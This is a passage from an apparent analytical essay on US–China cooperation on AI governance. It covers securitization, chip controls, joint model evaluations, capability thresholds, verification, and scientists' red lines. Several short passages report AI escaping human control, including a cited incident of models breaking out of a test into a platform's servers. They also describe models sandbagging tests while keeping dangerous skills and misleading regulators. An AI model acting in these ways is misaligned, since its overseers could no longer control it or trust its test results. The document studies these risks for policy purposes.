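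Trade best explains the timing of the AI talks and the choice of negotiators. Better evidence may come soon, when the trade truce expires on 10 January 2027. If the talks depend on trade relations, they should falter in the next tariff dispute. But if both governments are worried about AI accidents, they have a reason to keep the incident channel open during that dispute.

### Spillback, then spill-around

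The Geneva talks ended in spillback by Schmitter's measures, since the only official channel closed after one meeting. Cooperation in 2026 is closest to spill-around. The two governments now discuss more subjects, but through separate arrangements: an AI dialogue linked to trade talks, a channel for incidents and a planned memorandum on communication between their armed forces in a crisis. None of these arrangements allows decisions to be made without both governments.

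Even that classification may be generous, because the disappointment in Geneva did not prompt the search for alternatives that Schmitter's model requires. The governments left the subject alone until their leaders revived it. Researchers kept working together in the meantime, in Singapore and elsewhere, but they had no power to make officials return to the subject.

The record is slightly better on restraint than on authority. The nuclear statement and the military understanding would both limit what the two countries may do with AI if the governments defined and followed them. Neither restricts how capable their systems may become. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the United States tightened its controls on advanced AI chips for China.

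### Narrow talks or parallel national action

Supporters of narrow talks think officials should protect those talks from these wider disputes. Before the Geneva meeting, Graham Webster and Ryan Hass, writing for Brookings, urged the governments to concentrate on what they could realistically achieve, beginning with military uses of AI. Experts again discussed the practical side of the dialogue at a Brookings event in October 2026, according to China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026). The two sides can discuss how to test whether a model can help make a biological weapon without agreeing about chips or Taiwan, and if they had to agree on those subjects first, the discussion might never take place.

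George Chen, a consultant who spoke to Ng in Shenzhen, made an argument closer to spillover theory. He said the governments might choose something relatively easy in order to show results and build trust. But his example of an easy subject was farm trade, and his examples of harder ones were AI and chip controls.

Sceptics doubt that any talks can stay separate from political disputes, and China's past behaviour supports that doubt. In August 2022 it cut off climate and military talks with the United States after Nancy Pelosi, the speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan. In July 2024 it suspended nuclear arms control talks over American weapons sales to the island. Crisis channels have also failed. China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart when the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023. An AI incident line would be least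 reliable in the kind of crisis it is meant for.

The talks still have some value despite this record. They take little effort, and a channel that works in ordinary times could resolve an accident before it became a crisis. But the record is a strong reason not to make safety depend on them.

Some people prefer parallel national action, in which each government regulates its own companies for its own reasons and may invite the other to do the same. China already requires companies to register many generative AI services before offering them to the public. A California law that took effect in January 2026 requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. Neither measure needed the other country's consent. The nuclear statement of 2024 partly followed this pattern, since the United States made the promise first and China later matched it.

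Parallel action has also reduced weapons. In September 1991 President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would withdraw most of its short-range nuclear weapons from service abroad and at sea, and Mikhail Gorbachev replied with similar cuts eight days later. Because the cuts required no treaty or inspectors, the two leaders could act while the Soviet Union was collapsing, but the United States could never fully confirm that Russia had kept all of its promises. Biological weapons are a worse precedent, because the Soviet Union expanded its programme after Nixon ended the American one.

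How far the two countries can act in parallel on AI depends on how much each precaution would set back a country that took it alone. Suppose one country is three months ahead of the other. If it delayed each new model by two weeks for safety tests, it would keep most of its lead even if its rival did nothing, and it might prevent an expensive accident at home. If it paused for six months and its rival kept going, it would end up three months behind. Governments can adopt short testing delays separately, and some of the research that AI experts share would help them do it well. Before accepting a long pause, each government would want to know that the other had stopped too, which would require an agreement and some way to check compliance.

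## Treating AI as a security matter and its effect on technical exchange

While Trump and Xi talked about guardrails for AI, their governments were restricting the exchange of chips, models and people on national security grounds. This is a serious problem for functionalism, which depends on finding work that politicians are content to leave to specialists.

### How an issue becomes a security matter

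In *Security: A New Framework for Analysis* (1998), Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde called this process securitization. It begins when someone with authority, such as a president or a congressional committee, declares that an issue threatens the survival of something, usually the state. The speaker then asks an audience to accept measures that ordinary politics would not permit, such as secrecy, bans or emergency spending. The audience may be voters, a parliament or a small group of officials. If it agrees, the issue becomes a security matter; otherwise the attempt fails. The book, as quoted in E-IR's *Securitisation Theory*, compares such a declaration to a bet or a promise, because saying the words changes the situation.

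Governments do not classify dangers by size alone. *Against Aschenbrenner*, an essay criticising the case for an American race to superintelligence, imagines a coal-fired power station in country A whose smoke kills ten people a year in country B. Hardly anyone would expect B to bomb the power station, but many would expect B to bomb the launch site if A fired a missile that killed five people. This difference helped Europe's acid rain negotiators, who could bargain over tonnes of sulphur without anyone treating the smoke as an attack.

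Hoffmann defined high politics as whatever a government considers vital, and a technical subject can become high politics through securitization. Once it does, the things that make joint work useful, such as shared test results, begin to look dangerous. Critical Legal Thinking's *Key Concept* (2025) connects securitization to the security dilemma, in which one state's precautions look like preparations for attack and lead others to take precautions too. For example, a chip ban meant to slow a rival's army gives the rival a reason to build its own chips and hide its progress.

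### Chips, institutes and research money in the United States

The United States began restricting sales of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Morrison Foerster, finds a clear long-term trend towards tighter controls, with some reversals. In January 2025, for instance, the Biden administration issued a worldwide licensing system that also covered the weights of some AI models (the numbers a model learns in training), but the Trump administration announced in May that it would not enforce that system.

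The latest rule took effect on 19 November 2026, the day Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. Chinese companies had been renting computing power in countries such as Malaysia, where they could use chips they could not buy. A supplier now needs a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere that provides Chinese companies with more than 12 million points of processing power. Nvidia's H200, the best chip that China may buy, scores about 15,800 points. The limit is therefore equivalent to roughly 760 H200s, whereas leading AI developers use many thousands of chips.

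The Bureau of Industry and Security, which issued the rule, said that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written it (BIS, 2026). Treasury Secretary Bessent, who was also leading the AI talks with China, told CNBC that America's lead was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models, AsiaOne reports. The administration still weighs security against other interests. The new rule repealed the controls on model weights. ABC News reports in *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026) that Trump also suggested his commerce secretary might have delayed restrictions on a chip supplier to protect relations with China.

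The government bodies that test AI have also changed their names. Britain's AI Safety Institute became the AI Security Institute in February 2025, and its American counterpart became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation that June. In December the international network of such institutes dropped "safety" from its name. Yaqi Li argues in *AI Governance Research as the Proving Ground for U.S.–China Cooperation* (China Focus, 2026) that "safety" implies a shared risk and "security" an advantage over others. The British and American institutes have changed less than their new names suggest, since both still test models for dangerous abilities. But the American centre is now also instructed to look for threats in foreign adversaries' AI systems, and it has tested several Chinese models without China's involvement. This testing covers much of the technical work that a joint laboratory would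 do, but it is done only for the United States.

The main official agreement on joint research has narrowed too. Jimmy Carter and Deng Xiaoping signed it in January 1979, and the two governments usually renewed it every five years. When it came up for renewal in August 2023, they extended it for only months at a time. The version they signed in December 2024 runs for five years but covers only basic research and excludes what Washington calls critical and emerging technologies, including AI. It also adds rules on researchers' safety and equal access to data. Universities can still work together outside the agreement. The two governments preserved it by removing the subjects most important to their rivalry, much as the United States and the Soviet Union avoided militarily important research in the 1970s.

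Some members of Congress want to go much further. In January 2025 Senator Josh Hawley introduced a bill to ban Americans from AI research with Chinese institutions. That September the House of Representatives voted to deny federal research money to scientists with certain Chinese partners, but after universities objected, Congress left the measure out of the final defence law. In the terms of the 1998 book, the measure's supporters had convinced only one of the two audiences they needed.

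On 20 November 2026 the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House Select Committee on China published a joint report on Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) says the American companies examined in the report used these models for customer assistance, coding and taking inventory. The committees' chairmen compare the models to network equipment from the Chinese company Huawei, which Congress later paid to remove from American networks. They argue that a model is even harder to trace, because other developers can adapt it, rename it and build it into new products. The announcement, *China is Trying to Get U.S. Companies Addicted to Chinese AI Models* (House Select Committee on China, 2026), presents an ordinary choice of software as dependence on a hostile power.

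The chairmen do have evidence of danger, including reports that an attacker who broke into South Korean banks used a Chinese tool with a DeepSeek model. They also note that removing a model's safeguards can cost only a few thousand dollars. But people can also remove the safeguards from American open-weight models.

### China's restrictions and its complaint

China's leaders have defined security broadly for longer. In 2014 Xi Jinping set out a concept of national security that covers the economy, culture and technology as well as defence, and a 2015 law calls for core technologies to be "secure and controllable". Since 2021 the Data Security Law has required official checks before "important data" can leave the country. A counter-espionage law, revised in 2023, covers any documents or data related to national security but doesn't clearly define them. A Chinese laboratory that wanted to share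 test results from a powerful model with Americans would have to consider all these laws, and a cautious manager might refuse even a harmless exchange.

In early 2025 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that Chinese officials had also told leading AI researchers and entrepreneurs to avoid the United States. The officials feared that the travellers might reveal secrets, or that American authorities might detain them to gain leverage in negotiations. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged security flaws in the H20, a chip the company had designed for the Chinese market. According to the House report, Beijing has also reportedly considered limiting foreign access to its most advanced models.

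Beijing nonetheless accuses others of defining security too broadly. In July 2026 a commentary on the website of *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, urged countries to oppose this practice in AI and to stop putting their own security above everyone else's. The complaint is reasonable when American politicians treat a delivery company's customer service software as a national threat, but China's own laws define security at least as broadly.

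### What has happened to joint research

Much of the best evidence of harm to joint research comes from medicine. In 2018 the US National Institutes of Health began investigating whether scientists were hiding their foreign ties. Ruixue Jia and three colleagues (2024) studied more than 113,000 American scientists, comparing those who had worked with Chinese partners with those who had worked with partners in other countries. After the investigations began, the scientists with Chinese partners became less productive than the others, especially when the measure of productivity included citations. The comparison is fairly convincing because both groups had foreign partners and worked through the same pandemic.

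The number of Chinese students in the United States fell from about 373,000 in 2019–20 to about 266,000 in 2024–25. The pandemic and better universities in China explain some of the fall. American visa policy has also been unpredictable. In May 2025 the secretary of state promised to "aggressively revoke" the visas of some Chinese students, including those in critical fields, but in August Trump said he would welcome 600,000 Chinese students. The organisers of NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, opened a second site in Mexico City that year, partly because some researchers had trouble getting American visas.

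Joint AI papers have held up better. Stanford University's AI Index found that they roughly quadrupled between 2010 and 2021, although growth in 2021 was only 2.1 per cent, the slowest of the period. *Wired* magazine later counted NeurIPS papers with authors at both American and Chinese institutions, and found 134 out of 4,497 in 2024 (3.0 per cent) and 141 out of 5,290 in 2025 (2.7 per cent). Scientists may have moved away from sensitive subjects, which these figures would not show.

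Private talks have also continued, and securitization has cut researchers off from policymakers more than from one another. Li counts twelve rounds of the dialogue between Brookings and Tsinghua, whose participants last updated their glossary in January 2026. Participants in another series, the International Dialogues on AI Safety, wrote a list of red lines in Beijing in March 2024, including AI systems copying themselves without human approval. Foundations pay for much of this work, so it does not depend on government support. But Li finds that the Americans who attend rarely belong to the same circles as those who advise Congress on competing with China.

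### Fear of the rival and fear of the technology

A security framing does not have to divide rivals. *Macrosecuritization and security constellations* (Buzan and Waever, 2009) extended securitization theory to threats against something larger than a state, such as all of humanity. Nathan Sears, a Canadian political scientist, asked why great powers so rarely act on such threats. A memorial page, *Nathan A. Sears (1987-2023)*, summarises his dissertation, which covers attempts in the 1940s to put atomic energy under international control, the Biological Weapons Convention, and AI since 2014.

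Sears found two competing stories in these cases. In one, the technology threatens humanity and governments must restrain themselves together. In the other, a rival threatens the nation and the government must stay ahead. He thought the outcome depended on how stable the balance of power was, which domestic groups had the influence to promote each story, and what leaders believed about the threat. Where these conditions favoured the national story, fear of the other power outweighed fear of the shared danger. In 1946, for example, the United States proposed an international authority over nuclear materials but would have kept its own bombs until the controls were working. The Soviet Union rejected the proposal and continued building a bomb.

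Recent statements about AI mix the two stories. The July commentary in *Qiushi* described how OpenAI's models had escaped from a test and broken into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. It discussed whether AI could escape human control, then presented the incident as a result of America's market-led approach. The House report likewise describes hacking abilities that any country should fear, but focuses on the Chinese models that have them. *The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence* found a similar tension in 25 texts from governments, technical bodies and the media. Some texts named adversaries and justified extraordinary measures, while others described risks and recommended ordinary regulation. The sample is large enough to identify these ways of speaking but too small to measure how common each is.

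Sears's explanation is nearly circular, because great powers that agree a danger threatens everyone and takes precedence over their rivalry have already done most of what he wants to explain. They may also be more willing to describe a danger as shared when they have little to lose by cooperating. According to *Against Aschenbrenner*, he counted the ozone hole among the partial successes, but companies could affordably replace the chemicals that caused it, and no army depended on them. He also counted biological weapons, despite the secret Soviet programme.

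Hobson (2023), in *Existential security*, thinks Sears gives a largely positive picture of what security can achieve, and asks whether it would protect humanity or spread power around the globe. Particular governments would still hold any emergency powers to control AI on humanity's behalf, and other governments would have good reason to distrust them.

### Restraint between enemies

Nuclear arms control is the best argument that states can still cooperate on a subject they treat as a security matter. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit their missiles and nuclear tests, even though no subject was more important to their survival. The Cuban missile crisis brought them close to war in 1962, and within a year they had set up a direct line between their capitals and agreed to a partial test ban. Lewis-Jones (2025), in *Addressing humanity’s failure to establish existential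 security*, points out that national security and the survival of humanity often overlap, because a nuclear war would destroy the nations that the weapons are meant to protect. A government can therefore accept limits on its weapons purely out of self-interest.

That restraint depended on each side expecting the other to keep the bargain. Suppose a government values avoiding a shared disaster at 5 points and expects to lose 20 points if it stops and its rival carries on. If it thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that the rival will cheat, the expected gain from stopping is 3.5 points (70 per cent of 5) and the expected loss is 6 (30 per cent of 20), so it will not stop. If it thinks the chance is 10 per cent, the gain is 4.5 and the loss is 2, so it will stop. Greater fear of the disaster or less fear of falling behind would also make stopping more attractive. American policy since 2022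 has largely assumed that falling behind China in AI would be very dangerous, which makes a limit harder to accept even if officials take the shared risk seriously.

The two superpowers had also seen what a nuclear weapon does to a city. Even so, *My new article on how x-risky technology gets locked in*, an author's summary of a 2026 paper that builds on Sears, notes that when nuclear weapons were new, people disagreed about whether they threatened humanity. By the time leaders took the danger seriously enough to negotiate, both countries had large arsenals. Governments could likewise accept limits on AI only after building the systems they most need to limit.

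### The *Qiushi* essay of November 2026

Chinese officials pay attention to the shared danger. The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) reports that Chinese policymakers had been preparing for some of the risks that researchers at Anthropic warned about. On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen summit, *Qiushi* published an essay on the global governance of AI under the pen name Qing Yuan. The essay warned that the most advanced models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and that AI could develop goals its makers did not expect and even threaten human survival.

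jacquesthibs (2026), in *Trump on superintelligence*, reports that Matt Sheehan, an American specialist on Chinese AI policy, considers this the strongest language on such risks in so authoritative an outlet. But the essay does not call for slowing down, and some readers may take it as the journal's own view rather than a change of policy. It describes a threat to all of humanity without asking for exceptional measures, recommending safety research, warning systems and rules suited to each country. In the terms of the 1998 book, it goes only halfway to making AI a security matter for humanity.

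The essay blames unnamed countries for treating too much of AI as a security matter and for repeatedly imposing export controls. It complains that the resulting distrust has delayed the control of military AI and the joint assessment of risks. Its advice is almost purely functionalist, urging governments to start with less sensitive subjects, such as climate warnings, disease monitoring and disaster relief, and to build trust through practical projects before attempting harder ones.

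Joint work by China and the United States on flood forecasts would be useful in itself and might survive a crisis over Taiwan. But, like the smallpox campaign, it would not limit either side's weapons, and neither side would learn from it what the other's most powerful AI systems can do.

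## From joint AI evaluations to limits on capability

Joint testing of AI models is a more plausible route to a limit on capability than flood forecasts, because it would teach the United States and China something about each other's systems. First, testers in both countries would need common terms and tests, and would have to share their results. The two governments would then have to agree on a result that counts as dangerous, accept a duty that applies when a model reaches it, and find a way to check that the other side complies. According to spillover theory, trouble at each step should push the participants on to the next. Ten governments, not including China, have taken the early steps together, and companies and lawmakers have taken some of the later ones domestically.

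### The institutes' joint tests

In November 2024 government testing bodies from nine countries and the European Union launched the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in San Francisco. The countries were Australia, Canada, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. According to *U.S. Department of Commerce & U.S. Department of State Launch the International*, from the American standards institute NIST, they also issued a joint statement on how to assess the risks of advanced AI, which was a start on common terms. In December 2025 they dropped "safety" from the name and became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. MLex's *International Network of AI Safety Institutes renamed without 'safety'* (2025) quotes the British institute, the new coordinator, as calling this a "re-focus" on long-term priorities,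 emphasizing testing methods.

In a first trial, American, British and Singaporean testers gave the same school mathematics problems to Llama 3.1 405B, an open model from the American company Meta. According to the International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024), Singapore's testers scored the model at 89.9 per cent, the British at 94.8 and the Americans at 96.4. They exchanged code and records of the model's answers, and found they had set different limits on answer length and used different methods to extract the final figures. After they fixed these differences, Singapore's score rose to 96.2.

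Suppose that a score of 95 per cent on the school arithmetic test, which measures a harmless skill, had obliged Meta to delay the model. Based on the first results, only the American testers would have called for a delay. After the corrections, Singapore's testers would have done so too, while the British score, with a margin of error of 0.6 points, would still have been too close to 95 per cent to settle the question. In a reading test, the American score was 82.7 and the British score was 73.3, because the Americans had put more work into the instructions they gave the model.

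Singapore, Japan and the United Kingdom led a second exercise, which tested two open models in ten languages. The testers used another AI model to grade the answers, then had human reviewers check the grades. *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (International Network of AI Safety Institutes, 2025) reports that the reviewers found grading errors in several languages, especially those with less training data, such as Telugu and Farsi.

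The third exercise tested agents, which are AI systems that use tools to carry out tasks. *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) lists nine participants, not including the United States. One part tested whether agents would help with fraud or leak private information. It used two models and 156 tasks in each of nine languages, and the safer model behaved acceptably in only 33 to 57 per cent of cases, depending on the language. The AI graders disagreed with the human reviewers in 15 to 41 per cent of cases. For example, some agents began a harmful task and then paused to ask a question, which the reviewers counted as a failure and some AI graders counted as a pass. The reviewers also disagreed among themselves, for instance over whether an agent may send someone's personal data to a doctor without removing the name.

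The British institute led a separate part on hacking skills. Of one model's failed attempts, 40 per cent showed signs of a fault in the test computers, and in one task the instructions gave the wrong file name. Such faults make a model look less capable than it is, so a dangerous model could score below an agreed threshold by accident.

These exercises produced the kind of functional pressure Haas described, though on a very small scale. After the first exercise produced mismatched scores, the testers agreed on their instructions for the hacking tests before starting the second, which saved time. By July 2026 the network had completed a guide to automated testing, NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026). Testers gain from common methods because they can use each other's work, and hardly anyone loses.

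The same pressure does not give any government a reason to act on a model's score. Seah and colleagues wrote that they were mainly interested in methods, and they did not name the models they tested. *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (2025), from the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources, likewise says that the aim was "not ranking models". The network has therefore widened its technical work without gaining any authority over developers.

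### China's absence

No Chinese body took part in the three exercises, even though two of them tested models in Mandarin. Singapore ran those tests, and Australia repeated them in the second exercise. The China AI Safety and Development Association, which has been China's counterpart to the institutes since February 2025, does not belong to the network. The members can already test released Chinese models in Chinese, so their only technical need for a Chinese partner would be to test models that Chinese companies have not released. Unreleased models are also where both governments have the most to hide.

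The United States has also given the network a political purpose. NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) says that the American centre takes part to promote practices that "reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence". If China joined, its testers could help write the methods that other countries use, and American officials could no longer use the network to settle those methods with friendly governments first. A separate arrangement between the United States and China is more likely than Chinese membership.

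### What rivals can share safely

*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025), by Ben Bucknall, Saad Siddiqui and twenty co-authors, compares four risks of cooperation across four areas of safety research. Joint work might make the world's best AI systems more powerful, or help a rival catch up. It might also reveal secrets about something other than AI, such as weak points in a country's power grid. Finally, a partner could use its access to do harm, for example by hiding a flaw in shared software.

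| Area | Example of joint work | Main risk | How to reduce it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verification | Ways to confirm how much computing power a developer used | Inspectors learn about a data centre's hardware and security | Check only the facts that both sides have agreed to disclose |
| Protocols | A common definition of an AI incident | States promote standards that suit their own companies | Write down only what both sides already know |
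| Infrastructure | Shared computers or testing software | A partner misuses the computers or plants a flaw | Share general software rather than sensitive systems |
| Evaluations | Tests of whether a model can help with cyberattacks | The tests reveal secrets or help a rival improve its models | Choose less sensitive subjects, such as false or biased answers |

Bucknall and colleagues argued that rivals can share verification and protocols more easily than infrastructure and evaluations. They offered no data on how often joint work has leaked secrets and did not compare the benefits of each area, but their reasoning is persuasive. An evaluator tries to discover something about a model, such as what data its developer trained it on, while a verifier only checks a claim the developer has already made, such as that it used a particular dataset.

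Joint testing may not lead to a limit step by step, because rivals may find it easier to design a compliance check, which comes last in the chain, than to share test results, which come in the middle. They could safely share tests for biased answers, but a limit on dangerous capabilities depends on tests for weapons and hacking skills. Even the network's members are cautious about sharing these tests. *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), from Britain's AI Security Institute, reports that the Canadian institute argued for as much openness as possible but would still withhold data on hacking and on chemical, biological and nuclear hazards.

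The two governments most immediately need to cooperate on protocols, because their incident channel still lacks a definition of an incident. That need creates functional pressure, but a shared definition would only establish when to use the channel.

### Does better testing produce stronger models?

Critics of joint evaluation can object that it helps developers build the systems it is supposed to restrain. To find out the most a model can do, testers look for ways to improve its performance. For example, Bucknall and colleagues note that telling a model to "think step by step" raised scores on many tasks, and that some developers then built the technique into their products. A hard test also gives developers a target. A company that wanted a model that could break into computer networks could use a good hacking test to see which changes to the model were working.

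Developers take this risk seriously even with testers they trust. Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, let the evaluation group METR study how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative because it "could accelerate other AI developers". A treaty limiting how fast AI may improve would need such evidence, and Anthropic would be very unlikely to show Chinese inspectors what it withheld from American readers.

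The objection is weaker for the tests themselves. Leading companies in both countries already employ people to get the best performance out of their models, so a foreign tester's tricks would probably add little. Bucknall and colleagues also point out that competition for high scores is useful when a test measures safety. But the tricks may help a company that is behind more than they help the leader, and governments in a close race will care about that difference.

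Testers could share less by having each country run an agreed test on its own models, keep its methods secret, and report only whether the models passed. That would protect against leaks, but each side would have to trust the other's report. A developer that knew the questions in advance could also train a model to answer them wrongly while keeping the dangerous skill.

Some safety technologies are easier than others to separate from the thing they make safe. Bucknall and colleagues recount that in the early 1960s the United States gave the Soviet Union the basic design of a lock that prevents unauthorised people from setting off a nuclear weapon. The early locks were simple enough to explain without revealing how the weapons worked. Methods for protecting a model from theft might be shareable in the same way, but a full test of what the model can do would not be.

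### From test results to duties inside countries

Many AI companies already connect test results to duties. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading developers, describes safety frameworks in which companies specify in advance which model abilities would create an intolerable risk without enough safeguards. One example is the ability to help people with only basic technical training make and use biological or nuclear weapons. To test for a similar ability, a company can ask novices to simulate the main steps of a biological attack, some with a model's help and some without, and compare how many in each group succeed.

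In May 2025 Anthropic could not rule out that its new model, Claude Opus 4, had crossed such a threshold, so it released the model with stronger protection against theft and misuse. The test result did not stop Anthropic from building more capable models. Most company thresholds similarly require more safeguards as models improve, so they limit capability only if the safeguards are not ready in time.

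The European Union has moved these promises closer to law. Its code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, gives companies a way to show that they comply with the Union's AI Act. A company that signs the safety chapter must decide in advance what level of serious risk it will accept from its most capable models, and must not go ahead with a model that exceeds that level. The company still sets the level itself, although European officials can question its choice. The first signatories included OpenAI, Google and Anthropic but no leading Chinese developer.

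Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants the United States to go further. In September 2026, he argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies should improve their models more slowly so that safety work could keep up. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published on 30 November, set out five principles for a law. *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) describes them in detail. Developers would have to assess the risks of each new frontier model when they began to train it or use it internally. Government agencies, or private testers they license, would test the model for dangers such as biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of human control. The government could block its release or even its use inside the company. Outside evaluators would also work inside each developer, with roughly the access of an employee.

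The other two principles concern speed. Amodei wants a waiting period before a much more capable model can help build its successors, and rules on how fast capabilities advance across the industry. Parekh (2026), in *Dario's 'Pacing 2.0', a Speed Limit on AI Building AI*, cites a Reuters report that the law would set this wait at 60 to 90 days. Anthropic has adopted its own 14-day wait, which Amodei said could grow over time, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026). It has also postponed training its next model from November to January.

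These proposals cover most of the later steps between a test and a limit on capability, but they require a state that can license testers, enter buildings and punish companies. Their prospects are uncertain even in the United States. Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, reports a "chilly reception" outside Anthropic. Democrats take control of Congress in January, but Steven Cohen, a professor of public affairs, told Stanton he expects President Trump to veto any AI regulation.

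Amodei argues for a law because voluntary measures let a single company that defects put the public at risk. By the same reasoning, an American law alone would leave the public exposed to a careless Chinese developer. He supports coordination with China on safety but opposes a pause, partly because he does not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first. To keep China from catching up under his plan, he would tighten export controls and guard models and research secrets more closely. Those measures might make a slower pace acceptable in Washington, but they would also make it harder for American and Chinese testers to share results.

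### How quickly a threshold goes out of date

Two governments that agreed on a danger threshold would have to put a number on it. One candidate measure is METR's "time horizon", the length of task that a model can complete half the time, based on how long the task takes a skilled person. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, found that time horizons, measured mostly on software tasks, are doubling about every 3.6 months. In November 2026 the best public models had time horizons of up to 27 hours.

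Suppose that the United States and China had agreed that month to review any model with a time horizon of 108 hours or more before its release. If the trend continues, the horizon H after t months will be:

- H = 27 × 2^(t/3.6)

The best models would reach 108 hours after two doublings, or a little over seven months. After 18 months they would reach 864 hours, eight times the threshold, and many ordinary models would need a review. Negotiating the test-ban treaty took about two and a half years. At the present rate, the length of tasks that models can complete would grow about 320-fold in that time, to more than four working years for a skilled person. The trend may not last that long, and testing models on such tasks would be hard, but a threshold chosen at the start of the talks would probably be useless by the end.

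A model's time horizon is also hard to measure. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed METR's earlier data and found that the doubling time hardly changed under different assumptions, but the horizons themselves were less certain. If METR's estimates of how long tasks take people were off by as much as people typically differ from one another, a model's horizon would shift by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. A model measured at 108 hours could then be at 47 or 248. At the present pace, horizons take more than four months to grow by a factor of 2.3, so a government that wanted to postpone a review could gain that time by choosing the assumptions that suited it.

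Capability estimates become more uncertain when a test has too few tasks that are hard enough for the model. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, reported that METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 12 hours, with a range from 5.3 to 66 hours for this reason. Nobody could have said with confidence whether the model was above a 20-hour threshold. Cotra, who works at METR, had forecast in January that the best models would reach about 24 hours by the end of 2026, but within two months considered this much too low.

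If the governments raised the threshold automatically to keep up with improving models, it would never limit anyone. They could instead define it by a dangerous capability, such as guiding a novice through making a pathogen. That definition would not go out of date in the same way, although testers would need new tests for it. The governments would still have to decide what happens once a model reaches the threshold. Both countries could keep racing if they only had to add safeguards, while having to stop would set back the leading country most.

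A waiting period avoids part of this problem because days are easier to measure than capabilities, but someone still has to judge which models are so much more capable that the wait applies. A leading country could adopt Anthropic's 14-day wait on its own, but it could hardly do the same with the 90 days in Amodei's proposal. At METR's rate, a doubling takes about 110 days, so the shorter wait is about an eighth of a doubling and the longer one is about four-fifths.

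### Checking compliance

Past agreements show why such checks matter. In *Governing dual-use technologies*, Wasil, Barnett and colleagues (2024) compared five agreements on nuclear, chemical and biological weapons and on sensitive exports. They concluded that inspections had been vital to the nuclear and chemical agencies, while the lack of them had weakened the Biological Weapons Convention. The United States rejected one proposal for checking compliance with that convention because it feared exposing companies' secrets. Inspectors also need to know where to look. In 2002, an Iranian opposition group publicly exposed Iran's secret nuclear work, and inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency then followed.

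A secret AI model is harder to find than a nuclear plant, because it is a file that its owner can copy. The computers that train the largest models are easier to find, since they fill large buildings and use a lot of electricity. Much of the research on verification therefore concerns chips. Inspectors might count them, or attached devices might record how much computing a company has done. Bucknall and colleagues describe the hardware methods as early-stage and warn that they would have to resist physical tampering. Mathematical proofs that a system will behave as specified work for some software but are still inadequate for language models.

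Checks on computing power would not directly reveal what a model can do. Developers keep finding ways to get the same capability from less computing power, so a limit would have to become stricter over time to hold capability steady. These checks would also miss a stolen model, or improvements that a company made after the main training.

Inspections would expose different secrets on each side. American companies would worry about their research methods and security. China would have to let outsiders count chips that the United States may have forbidden it to buy, and Washington could use the count to tighten its export controls. Bucknall and colleagues suggest borrowing from the Open Skies Treaty, which let countries fly over each other's territory with cameras of an agreed resolution. Instruments for inspecting data centres could similarly report only whether a centre had exceeded a set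 amount of computing. Either country might still suspect the other of building a hidden flaw into a jointly designed instrument, so Bucknall and colleagues propose developing such tools in public and paying people to find flaws in them.

American and Chinese researchers could begin this work before either government wanted a limit, as the test-ban experts did. They would not need to see each other's most powerful models, since they could practise on open models and ordinary data centres. But the work would not force their governments to adopt a limit, because a method for counting chips works equally well whether or not anyone has promised to use fewer of them.

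## Who could press for AI limits across borders

American and Chinese researchers could work out how to verify compliance with a limit on AI before either government wanted one, but someone would still have to persuade the governments to adopt it. In the theory of political spillover, groups that gain from cooperation do this. They need an interest in a common rule, allies across the border and a way to reach political leaders. The German union leaders who came to support the Coal and Steel Community had all three.

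### Scientists and their red lines

Scientists are the best organised of the groups that could press for AI limits across borders. Yoshua Bengio of Montreal, Stuart Russell of Berkeley, and Andrew Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin of Tsinghua University in Beijing started the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) in October 2023. The group held its fifth meeting in London in April 2026, according to Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026).

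At the second meeting, in Beijing in March 2024, Bengio, Yao, Geoffrey Hinton and others proposed five "red lines". Under IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), no AI system should:

- be able to reproduce or upgrade itself unless people have expressly agreed and taken part
- act to increase its own power unduly
- substantially help anyone to design weapons of mass destruction
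- be able to carry out cyberattacks by itself that cause serious financial losses or similar harm
- be able to consistently mislead its designers or regulators about whether it might cross the other lines.

Most of these are capability limits, because they restrict what a system can do as well as how people use it. The scientists also wanted governments to register the most powerful models and to give countries access to world markets only if their rules met a global standard. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, from a meeting in Venice later that year, added that developers should have to show their own governments that their systems would not cross the lines.

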